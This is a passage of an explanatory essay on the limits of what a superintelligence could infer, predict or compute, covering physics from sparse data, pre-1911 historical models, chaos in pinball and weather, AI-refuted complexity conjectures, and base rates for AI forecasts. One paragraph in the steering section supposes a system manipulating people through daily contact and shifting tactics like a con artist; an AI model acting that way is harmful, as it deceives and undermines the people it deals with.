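Another reply is that the system could study the light instead of the fall. Shadows suggest a distant source, and water drops on the apple bend the rays. In principle, a system could infer electromagnetism from the light, then the constant speed of light, and then relativity. This route seems the most promising because it doesn't depend on measuring a tiny force. But a webcam reduces the spectrum at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the system doesn't know what the camera's filters let through. The camera has already processed the light, so the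 system can't recover from the picture any information that the camera discarded.

Background detail could help much more, and titotal makes an exception for astronomical data behind the apple. A long, precise record of the night sky might show the drift in Mercury's orbit, though three frames would not.

A more ambitious reply starts from the fact that apples exist. Apples need chemistry, which might not exist in a world that ran on Newton's mechanics alone. A system that could work out which laws allow apples, cameras and programmers would rule out many simple alternative laws. It could even learn something from computer-generated apples, since whoever made them had seen real ones. This argument might work for a mind with unlimited computing power, but it supports quantum mechanics much more than general relativity, because stable atoms need quantum mechanics, while Newton's gravity is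 enough to hold a planet together.

The most important practical reply is that real AI systems don't start from nothing. titotal agrees that no real system would be nearly as constrained as the one in the thought experiment. Current models start with most of published physics, which can let them make a lot of progress without new observations. In July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues warned that if current trends continued, AI might struggle ever to propose a serious contender for a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. That November, the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted such a theory, developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to 自由時報's *挑戰物理學百年難題！史丹佛學者攜手GPT-6 Astra提出量子重力新理論* (2026), the paper reports that the theory avoids some of the infinities that have long troubled physicists and gives results about black holes that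 agree with existing theory. This agreement is a good sign, but physicists will still need observations to choose between this theory and any rival that agrees equally well.

Yudkowsky's side is right on the weak reading of the passage, since a superintelligence with enough mathematics could think of general relativity even without the frames. But the frames give almost no reason to favour Einstein's theory over its rivals, so titotal's side is right on the strong reading.

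In an intermediate version of the claim, general relativity enters the system's hundred most probable theories without becoming more probable relative to Newton's. This could happen because the frames rule out worlds where nothing falls, which raises the probability of every theory that survives. Whether it would happen depends on the system's prior, and nobody has worked that out.

### Training a model on the physics of 1911

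Demis Hassabis proposed testing whether a model that knows only pre-1911 science could come up with general relativity. This test is fairer than the apple example because Einstein completed the theory in 1915 from roughly the same starting point, so the inputs were enough for at least one person. If a model fails, the problem is probably the model itself or too little of the old physics in its training data. Slightly earlier, *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had proposed the general idea of testing for superintelligence through creative leaps such as relativity.

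Einstein had few observations to go on, as Zahavy stresses, but a new theory of gravity also had to agree with special relativity, reduce to Newton's theory where gravity is weak, and explain why everything falls at the same rate. Few theories meet all three requirements, so a handful of measurements could be enough to choose among them.

Nobody has yet reported a model that passes. 张, summarising an article in *Nature*, writes that several teams built historical models this year and that the results are still far from an Einstein-style breakthrough.

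Michael Hla's pre-1900 model, which once came close to the idea of the photon, is one of these. It is tiny by current standards, with 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The card also notes that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, which is why a separate version excludes it.

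Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) quote Hassabis's question in *Introducing talkie*, but their model can't be used to answer it because its cutoff is 1930, when general relativity had been in print for 15 years. They chose that cutoff because works up to then were in the public domain in the United States.

The model can still do a little that its training never covered. After seeing a few examples of Python, a programming language from decades after its cutoff, it wrote some correct programs. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single lines or small edits of the examples, far simpler than a new theory of gravity.

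*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a more suitable cutoff. Its developers check for leaks by asking the model about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests that the training data include later text. Even a perfect 1913 cutoff would make the test slightly too easy, because Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity that year.

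These failures are only weak evidence about what a strong model could do with old physics. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far less capable than those of late 2026, and a 1911 cutoff would leave even less text to train on.

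The quality of the old text is another obstacle. A model trained on text from conventional scanning software learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Newer AI transcribers are more accurate, but they tend to insert modern facts, which would ruin the test. It may therefore be hard to build a model that is strong enough to discover relativity while ensuring that its training data never mention it.

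A model may also fail to find an answer that is in its data. Newton worked out the law of gravity largely from how the planets move. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* discusses a model that Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained on simulated orbits. The orbits followed Newton's laws exactly, but the model learned wrong laws from them.

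## Checking whether the answer can be predicted or computed

A system can have excellent data and still be unable to give an answer. If the question is about the future, tiny errors in the data may grow until the prediction is useless. If the answer follows from the data by calculation, the calculation may take longer than anyone can wait. People have used both obstacles to argue that even a superintelligence would face firm limits. Both arguments are sound for some questions, but people often apply them to claims they don't cover.

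### Chaos in a pinball machine

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, illustrates this with a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius *R* = 2 cm stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps of *L* = 5 cm between them. A ball bounces from disk to disk at constant speed.

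Suppose we know the ball's direction perfectly but its position only to within a tiny distance *d*, so that it could be on either of two parallel paths *d* apart.

1. The two paths hit the disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces directions that differ by at least *d*/*R* radians.
2. The ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference. The paths now diverge by at least 2*d*/*R* radians.
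3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least 2*dL*/*R* apart.

With these measurements 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If we know the starting position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

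Better measurement helps surprisingly little:

| Starting uncertainty | Bounces until it exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 1 picometre | 15 |

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely lets us predict only about four more bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and 5 to the power 4.3 is 1,000. Equivalently, the better measurement supplies 10 more bits about the position, and each bounce uses up 2.3 of them. Thinking harder doesn't help, because we already know the rules of the game, which are simple geometry.

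Heninger says nobody could place the ball more precisely than an atom's width, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would then make its velocity too uncertain. That seems wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow someone to predict about 22 bounces. A more serious obstacle at the atomic scale is that the ball and the disks consist of jiggling atoms, so their surfaces have no exact position. But even 22 bounces is a very low limit for a mind of unlimited intelligence.

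Heninger's general argument is a reply to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the world. Unless its measurements were perfect, such an intellect would soon be unable to predict chaotic systems, however much memory and computing power it had. A superintelligence would therefore not be omniscient, and on some tasks it might do little better than people.

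The argument applies to detailed predictions, and Heninger accepts that much else stays predictable. A good simulation can predict how often balls escape within five bounces, even though nobody can predict where the ball will be after 50. In messier systems, even the averages can shift unpredictably. Some patterns may still hold in those systems, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy divides between large and small swirls. A superintelligence might also find patterns that people have missed.

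### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The weather is the most familiar chaotic system, and the usual estimate is that it can be predicted at most two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. In the early computer model that Charney's group studied, errors doubled every five days. More detailed simulations have since put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

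Weather may be even harder to predict than pinball in one respect. On the pinball table, an uncertainty grows by the same factor with each bounce, however small it is. In the atmosphere, errors about small things such as single storm clouds should grow much faster than errors about large pressure systems, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. If halving the error added one day, halving it again added half a day, and so on, all the improvements together could not add more than two days. Strictly, the "butterfly effect" refers to this faster growth of smaller errors.

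Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They took the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 times in 2020 and adjusted each one to make GraphCast's forecast match the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed above the usual usefulness threshold for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days.

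GraphCast can therefore follow the real weather for about a month from some starting states. Nobody can forecast this way, though, because finding such a state requires knowing the weather in advance. Vonich and Hakim say that finding one in real time is an open problem.

It is also unclear how much the result reveals about the atmosphere, since the adjustments may partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting states, which improved the forecasts about as much. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models. The gap between the two models'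 improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of those changes were real corrections to the weather record.

Another difficulty is that AI weather models seem to lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They ran the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In the 24-hour version, small errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, small errors grew fast, much as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts stayed skilful for only two days. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that produce a range of forecasts and found that they also struggled to reproduce the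 rapid early growth of small errors.

A month-long match may be unsurprising in a model where small errors barely grow. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that, since the forecasts followed the real atmosphere, small errors may have little effect on large weather systems, and the models may lose little by leaving them out. The disagreement is about how strongly errors spread from small scales to large ones, and these experiments don't settle it. The two-week limit now looks less secure, but only real forecasts, made before the weather happens, could overturn it.

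News coverage can make it sound as though a model has already overcome the limits that chaos places on forecasting. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026), for example, presents the model as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. Whether a six-week forecast challenges the theory depends on what it predicts. A forecast that the fifth week will probably be wetter than usual is compatible with chaos, because it is about averages, but it would be surprising if a model could reliably predict rain on the Tuesday afternoon of that week.

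### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger also concludes that if you can't predict what a system will do, you can't plan to do consistently well at it. Critics have attacked this inference much more than the calculation, and they seem right to.

Heninger's own article contains a good counterexample. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, keeping it away from the parts of the board where it bounces chaotically. Heninger takes this as support, because the players can't master the chaotic region and have to avoid it. But they still get very high scores, so the 12-bounce limit on prediction doesn't limit how well someone can play.

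An agent that can act while the ball is moving doesn't need to avoid the chaotic region either. Suppose a player can measure the ball's position to within a millimetre at each disk and give it a small nudge. The uncertainty grows to about five millimetres by the next disk, where the player measures again and corrects the path. The ball could stay between the disks for a thousand bounces, even though the player never predicts more than one bounce ahead. The player needs at least 2.3 bits of new information per bounce to offset the growth in uncertainty, but a cheap camera supplies far more than that.

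Engineers routinely control unstable systems this way. In experimental fusion reactors, fast feedback holds in place a hot plasma that would otherwise escape within a fraction of a second. Some unstable systems can be stabilized without measurements. For example, a rigid pendulum will stand upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

An agent can also succeed without predicting or controlling the chaotic part. A chess program can't predict which moves a beginner will make, but it will almost certainly win. A city can build a flood wall without being able to forecast floods a year ahead, and people reached the Moon without being able to predict everything. A system competing with people only has to do better than they do, and they face the same chaos.

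These replies have limits too, because steering requires frequent observations and some way to act on them. A system that answers one question and receives no further input has neither. People can also resist being steered. Heninger suggests that chaos in the human brain might make people harder to manipulate. That is plausible if the manipulator can send only a single letter and needs it to have an exact effect months later, but it is much less reassuring if the manipulator talks to the victim every day and can change tactics, as ordinary con artists do.

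Chaos is therefore strong evidence against claims that a system can predict a detailed outcome far in advance, such as where a pinball will be after 30 bounces. It is much weaker evidence against claims that a system can achieve something, such as keeping the ball in play for an hour. The plausibility of that second kind of claim depends on how often the system can observe and act, and how much an error can grow in between.

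### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some answers follow from the data with certainty but may take too long to compute. The standard example is 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it. If the choices are whom to invite to dinner, one condition might be "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". The question is whether some combination of choices satisfies every condition. With *n* choices there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 100 choices give about 10³⁰, far too many to try one by one.

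Cleverer methods skip most combinations. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit on how much such methods can help, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every method needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, where *n* is the number of choices and *c* is some fixed number above zero. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra choices would double that minimum. Researchers have used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are also hard.

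In October 2026, AI refuted the hypothesis. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method solves 3-SAT in a number of steps whose exponent grows roughly like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). That exponent divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can work. OpenAI also released a proof of a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic had its own refutation, and according to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core method on October 16 with no human input.

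A stronger version of the hypothesis was disproved at the same time, so the arguments for many results that depended on either version no longer work. One such result was that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among *n* people takes exponential time. Fortnow points out that these results may still be true for some other reason.

Other hard problems are unaffected. The new method doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many choices.

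The P versus NP question also remains open. It asks whether 3-SAT and a huge family of other problems can be solved in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The new method is still far slower than that for large *n*. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, though he still thought P versus NP would need new techniques that AI wouldn't find alone.

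The refutation also has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ choices and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. Existing programs solve many large practical puzzles quickly, and Fortnow expects the new method never to beat them. These programs are fast because practical puzzles are often much easier than the hardest puzzles of the same size, which are the ones the hypothesis was about. So even when experts believed the hypothesis, it was a poor reason to think that an AI couldn't solve a particular puzzle.

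### Why "no known method" is weaker than a theorem

*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) contains Bill Gasarch's notes from two years earlier on why experts believed in several limits on how fast problems can be solved. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two others, the reasons were mainly that many people had looked for a faster method without finding one, and that Gasarch thought none existed. The case that P does not equal NP was somewhat better, because a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP, which seems too good to be true.

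All three of the less supported limits were disproved within about a month. One was for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps, and experts believed that no method could lower the exponent at all. Anthropic's AI lowered it to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that would save about 1% of the steps, if the new method had no extra overhead. The exact claim was false, but "about *n*²" is still a good description of the best known method. Gasarch suggests that researchers could now conjecture a limit of *n* to the power 1.5, though AI might beat that too.

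An impossibility theorem rules out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, while a record of failed attempts covers only what people tried. Those failures count for more if the attempts were likely to succeed had a method existed. A thousand researchers who learned the same techniques may all miss the same idea, so their failures are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent failures. A new kind of searcher, such as a strong AI model, can then quickly find a method they missed.

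Fortnow thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove complexity assumptions soon, but also that nobody could be completely confident in them (*The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Computational Complexity, 2016). Both statements were reasonable, and the assumptions lasted another ten years.

We hear about the conjectured limits that AI overturned, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that most such limits are false. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October, Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the company's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it tried. One of those solutions proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a conjectured limit which implies that even approximate answers to some problems are hard to compute. Gasarch had believed that conjecture as well, and scored himself as right on one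 of four.

Sometimes a limit turns out to be stricter than people expected. Many researchers had hoped to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in little more than *n*² steps. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent can't go below 2.25. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that such a proof might be possible. He compares it to dividing any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, which people "knew" for centuries was impossible, though they had no proof and no idea what one would look like.

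Even a theorem holds only under its conditions. The theorem about angles assumes an unmarked ruler, and the task becomes possible with two marks on the ruler. The theorem about multiplying tables covers only methods built from ordinary arithmetic steps. So when someone says that a task is mathematically impossible for AI, it helps to ask whether anyone has proved it, and whether the proof covers the task people care about. For example, a delivery company can do very well with a route 1% longer than the shortest one, and the difficulty of finding the shortest route through every possible map doesn't prevent that.

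## Setting a starting probability

Suppose someone claims that by the end of 2027, an AI model will name the right English county from a photo of bare soil at least half the time. England has 48 counties, so identifying the right one takes about 5.6 bits of information. Soil varies with climate and the rock beneath it, so a photo might supply some of that information, and no theorem rules the claim out. If nobody has tested the claim yet, anyone judging it has to start with a prior.

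### From Hume to Sagan

Many people would ask for extraordinary evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised that demand in a 1979 book that discussed levitation and visits by aliens. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the idea to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. In 1748 David Hume considered a report that a piece of lead had hung in the air when someone let go of it. He argued that the evidence for such a report must outweigh the evidence from all the times people have seen lead fall.

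Pierre-Simon Laplace put the idea in terms of probability in 1812, using an urn of a million balls, only one of them black. Suppose a witness who gets colours wrong once in 100 times says that someone drew the black ball. The witness is almost certainly mistaken, because in 100 million draws the black ball would come up about 100 times, but the witness would wrongly report it about a million times.

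A low prior isn't always this hard to overcome. If the balls are numbered instead, and the same witness reports number 413,207, that draw was also a one-in-a-million event. But the report is 99% likely to be right, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 999,999 other numbers. For the same reason, an AI naming the right stranger out of millions is strong evidence, provided nobody leaked the answer.

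Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and Deming complains that people now use the maxim against any claim outside the mainstream.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

Deming thinks a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations show the exact opposite. By this standard, the claim that a stone will float in the air is extraordinary, because stones have always fallen. The claim that someone could build a flying machine never was, because stones have no engines or wings, so their falling isn't evidence against it. Deming doesn't consider a claim extraordinary just because it is new or contradicts most experts.

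The soil claim is ordinary by this test, since nobody has watched thousands of identical attempts fail. The claim that a superintelligence could deduce relativity from three frames of a falling apple would be ordinary for the same reason. Deming counts earlier failures only if the conditions were identical in every respect. That can't be right, because an inventor could add one new gear to a perpetual-motion machine and no earlier failure would count against it. Every new AI model differs from the last, so almost no claim about one would count as extraordinary under this rule. Deming's account works better as a warning against calling something extraordinary just because it is new.

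Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, gives two other marks of an extraordinary claim: details that nothing yet supports, and a conflict with deep regularities about causes. In its global warming example, someone who had never seen a temperature record could predict from how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light that adding more of it would warm the Earth. The prediction might break a pattern such as "summers here never go above 30°C", but that pattern is an effect of the atmosphere, so it is much less reliable than the facts about the gas.

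"No computer has ever done this" is usually a shallow pattern of the same kind, because it depends on the methods and hardware people have had so far. The data processing inequality is much deeper, since no new method can get around it. The claim that three frames of an apple favour Einstein over Newton is therefore extraordinary by Arbital's account. The soil claim breaks no deep regularity, but "county" and "half the time" are unsupported details that need evidence, because people drew the county borders and the soil on either side is often the same.

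According to Arbital, huge consequences don't make a claim less probable, because the laws of physics are the same whether or not an outcome matters to people. High stakes may justify acting on a small probability, but they don't change it. A motive to lie doesn't lower the prior either. If a stranger offers to rent you a flat in New York, it may be a scam, but it's ordinary for someone to own a flat in New York. If the person making the soil claim is looking for investors, their word is weaker evidence, but the photos are just as informative.

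In *Epistemics*, a series about reasoning in the effective altruism movement, Thorstad (2023) worries more about people who believe too easily. He argues that it is nowhere near enough to show that an extraordinary claim is physically possible, that current evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations support it. He includes ambitious forecasts about AI among the claims that need much more support. "Soil varies, so a model could learn to place it" is this sort of weak support. It would almost certainly be true even if the soil claim were false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

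Thorstad criticizes the economist Robin Hanson, among others, for giving substantial weight to the idea that secret devices, from Earth or beyond it, explain some UFO sightings. Thorstad found no argument in Hanson's post against the usual explanation, that the observers made mistakes. People have reported over 100,000 sightings since 1940, so even a very rare kind of mistake would produce many baffling reports.

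Thorstad seems right that showing something is possible does little to show that it is true. But he identifies extraordinary claims by what "most observers" think, which is a poor guide. In early 2025, most observers would probably have found it extraordinary to claim that an AI could identify who wrote an unpublished 125-word passage, yet ordinary tests were enough to make that claim credible.

Arbital and Thorstad also treat expert opinion differently. Thorstad criticises Yudkowsky for being confident, with no serious background in economics, that the Bank of Japan's policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. For Thorstad, an amateur's disagreement with a leading central bank is part of what makes the claim extraordinary. Arbital leaves the number of believers out of the prior and counts expert agreement as evidence. The choice matters little, because Bayes's rule multiplies the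 prior by the strength of the evidence, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. The main risk is counting the experts' doubts twice, once in the prior and again as evidence.

Arguing over whether to call a claim "extraordinary" is often unproductive. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the danger from AI as an ordinary claim because it follows from five simple premises. A commenter replied that every rational person thinks their own conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by that standard nobody would find their own claim extraordinary. It is more useful to estimate the claim's probability, and a base rate is a good place to start.

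### The record of AI forecasts

Deming finds Laplace's urn unhelpful because scientists never know what is in it. Past cases can give a rough starting probability, but people disagree about which cases to count for AI.

Sceptics often cite the field's early forecasts. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* notes that it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

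Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of these forecasts and concluded that people often exaggerate the hype of the period. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting such a machine in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article was full of errors.

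Later attempts to score the long record also had problems. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions and found that people most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, a result that Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced to a misread spreadsheet column. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts in general, partly because many were too vague to score. The early AI forecasts that people remember are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to retell spectacular misses.

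Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies were already at $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In August 2025 Todd himself forecast that the top score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The top score had reached 94% by September 2026.

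Forecasts from 2022 missed by even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the results AI later achieved on four mathematics and language tests. For a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, they gave 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median expert expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 10,000.

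Forecasters who had already expected fast progress did better, but some of them expected too much. Epoch AI's comparison covers 421 people, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical programming, was 88%, and the best model reached 80.9%. But they expected three leading AI companies to make $16 billion in revenue, and the companies made $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reported the same pattern on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with forecasts somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of extremely rapid progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. By their measures, AI was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised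 to about 75%.

Forecasters have since raised their expectations, but AI progress can still quickly overtake their forecasts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked for predictions of the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

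The loudest predictions have a much worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five that had been settled by September, and only one had come true. One of the misses was the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error, which may be why Todd found company leaders only a little too optimistic. Todd's scoring is more useful for choosing a career, where the pace of change matters more than the exact date, and the Ledger's is more useful to someone whose contract expires in December.

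Claims that AI can't do something are harder to score. If they have no date, a later success can prove them wrong, but no number of failures can prove them right. Undated promises that AI will do something have an advantage, because no failure can prove them wrong. The score also depends on how literally a claim is read. In a 1965 critique of AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus often called things impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right about those methods, and for roughly the right reasons. But digital computers can now do many things that those methods couldn't, so anyone who took his words literally would have been badly misled.

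Other denials rested on weaker arguments. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser points out that Taube never seems to explain why the theorem would stop a machine but not a human brain. These two cases suggest giving more weight to a denial that explains what a particular method lacks than to one that covers every possible machine.

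### Choosing among the records

The table turns four of these records into base rates. The raw share of successes is unreliable with so few cases, since three failures out of three don't make success impossible. Laplace suggested adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that *k* successes in *n* cases give an estimate of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

| Reference class | Cases | AI got there in time | Estimate |
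|---|---|---|---|
| The early forecasts by Simon, Good and Minsky | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Loud public predictions (AI Forecast Ledger) | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| Median forecasts of test scores for 2025 (Epoch AI) | 5 | 4 | 71% |
| Test results that superforecasters thought unlikely (Forecasting Research Institute) | 4 | 4 | 83% |

Someone could therefore start anywhere from 20% to 83% and truthfully say that the number came from the historical record. The estimates are also very rough. Exactly one of five loud predictions would come true about 20% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and about 16% of the time if it were 50%. The four test results in the last row resulted largely from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent cases.

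The best reference class is usually the one whose cases resemble the claim in the ways that affect whether it comes true. Good and Minsky predicted machines that could do almost everything, using methods that researchers have since abandoned, so their record is weak evidence about a test with soil photos. The forecasts of test scores are a closer match, because they concern a defined task and a date about a year away.

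### Progress and hidden facts

Even the best of these classes leaves out an important way for the soil claim to fail. A photo of soil may not show which county it came from, and then no amount of progress will help. Any claim that certain data reveal a hidden fact can fail this way. FrontierMath doesn't capture this risk because each question has an answer that follows from the question, so better models can be expected to find more of the answers. Simon's chess forecast doesn't capture it either, because it was wrong only about the date.

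A claim that a model can infer a hidden fact can also look true when it is false. If all the photos from Kent came from one camera, a model could learn to recognise the camera and seem to recognise Kent. Some published results have relied on shortcuts like this, so the starting probability should be based on the share of earlier claims of the same kind that held up on data from elsewhere.

The soil claim needs both kinds of base rate:

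P(claim) = P(the photos contain enough) × P(a model succeeds by the end of 2027, if they do)

For the first factor, suppose someone finds 20 earlier claims about reading hidden facts from data, and six of them held up. (Both figures are invented.) Laplace's rule gives 7/22, or 32%.

The second factor can come from the table. Someone who isn't sure which class fits best can give each one a weight and take the average. With weights of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, from the top row to the bottom, the average is

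0.1 × 20% + 0.2 × 29% + 0.5 × 71% + 0.2 × 83% = 60%

The prior for the soil claim is then 0.32 × 0.60, or about 19%. The progress classes alone would have given 60%, about three times as much.

Some evidence suggests that averaging helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. This benefit came from combining different people's forecasts, but it should partly carry over to combining estimates from different reference classes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

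Averaging works badly for very unlikely claims. A class with a 50% success rate and a weight of 10% adds five percentage points to the prior, even if the rate in every other class is one in a million. The record of test scores should therefore get no weight for a claim that contradicts a theorem.

For less extreme claims, people who prefer different reference classes can agree fairly quickly once evidence comes in. Someone who took the second factor only from the early forecasts would start the soil claim at 6%, and someone who used only the superforecasters' misses would start it at 27%. One test with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise them to 58% and 88%, and a second, independent test that strong would raise them to 96% and 99%. If a decent test can be run in an afternoon, it is rarely worth taking much longer than that to choose the perfect class.

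AI systems can now help set the prior too. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how far this extends to other kinds of questions. A question about soil photos is unusual, so an AI's answer is best used as a check on one's own estimate.

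### The cost of added detail

Every detail that might be false makes a claim less probable. For any two statements *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*)

The last factor can't be more than 1, so adding *B* can never raise the probability. The probability stays the same only if *B* is certain once *A* is true. The invented figures below give the probability of the soil claim as its details are added one at a time, and then as two more are added.

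| Claim | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Chance of the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| A model will someday beat guessing at naming the county | – | 70% |
| … and be right at least half the time | 40% | 28% |
| … by the end of 2027 | 70% | 20% |
| … and the model will come from one named company | 50% | 10% |
| … and cost less than a cent per photo | 80% | 8% |

None of the details is outlandish, but together they reduce 70% to 8%.

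Details can mislead because they often make a claim sound more believable. "The model will read the clay's colour, match it to a geological map and use the moss to choose between neighbouring counties" is more vivid than "the model will name the county", but it is less probable because the model might name the county in some other way. The longer version may still teach the listener something, such as that much of Devon has red soil. That is a good reason to raise the probability of both versions, but the shorter one remains more probable.

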